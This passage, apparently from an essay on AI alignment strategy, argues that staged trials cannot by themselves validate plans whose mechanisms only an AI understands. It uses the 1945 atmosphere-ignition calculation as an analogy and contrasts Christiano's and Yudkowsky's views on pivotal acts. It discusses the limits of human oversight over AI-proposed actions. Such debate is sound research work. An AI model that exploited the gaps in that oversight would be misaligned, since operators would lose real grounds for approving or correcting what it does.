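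Operators could respond by lengthening the stages and monitoring more widely, which would help a good deal for most plans. But to decide how long to wait and what to measure, they need to know roughly how quickly the harm would appear and whether it grows in proportion to the number of runs, and they can't learn this from the trials themselves. A person can know such things about a mechanism without understanding it completely, as doctors do with lithium, but not while knowing nothing about it. Somebody also has to approve the first trial, before there are any results.

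Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. No smaller explosion could have settled the question. They went ahead because calculations, based on what they knew about atomic nuclei, showed that the atmosphere would not ignite. If those calculations had depended on physics that only an AI knew, they would have had no good grounds for approving the test.

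A supporter of staged trials can concede this and say that operators should reject any such plan. Christiano could accept that rule fairly easily, since his hopes don't rest on a pivotal act, but Yudkowsky would expect the plans that pass it to be too weak.
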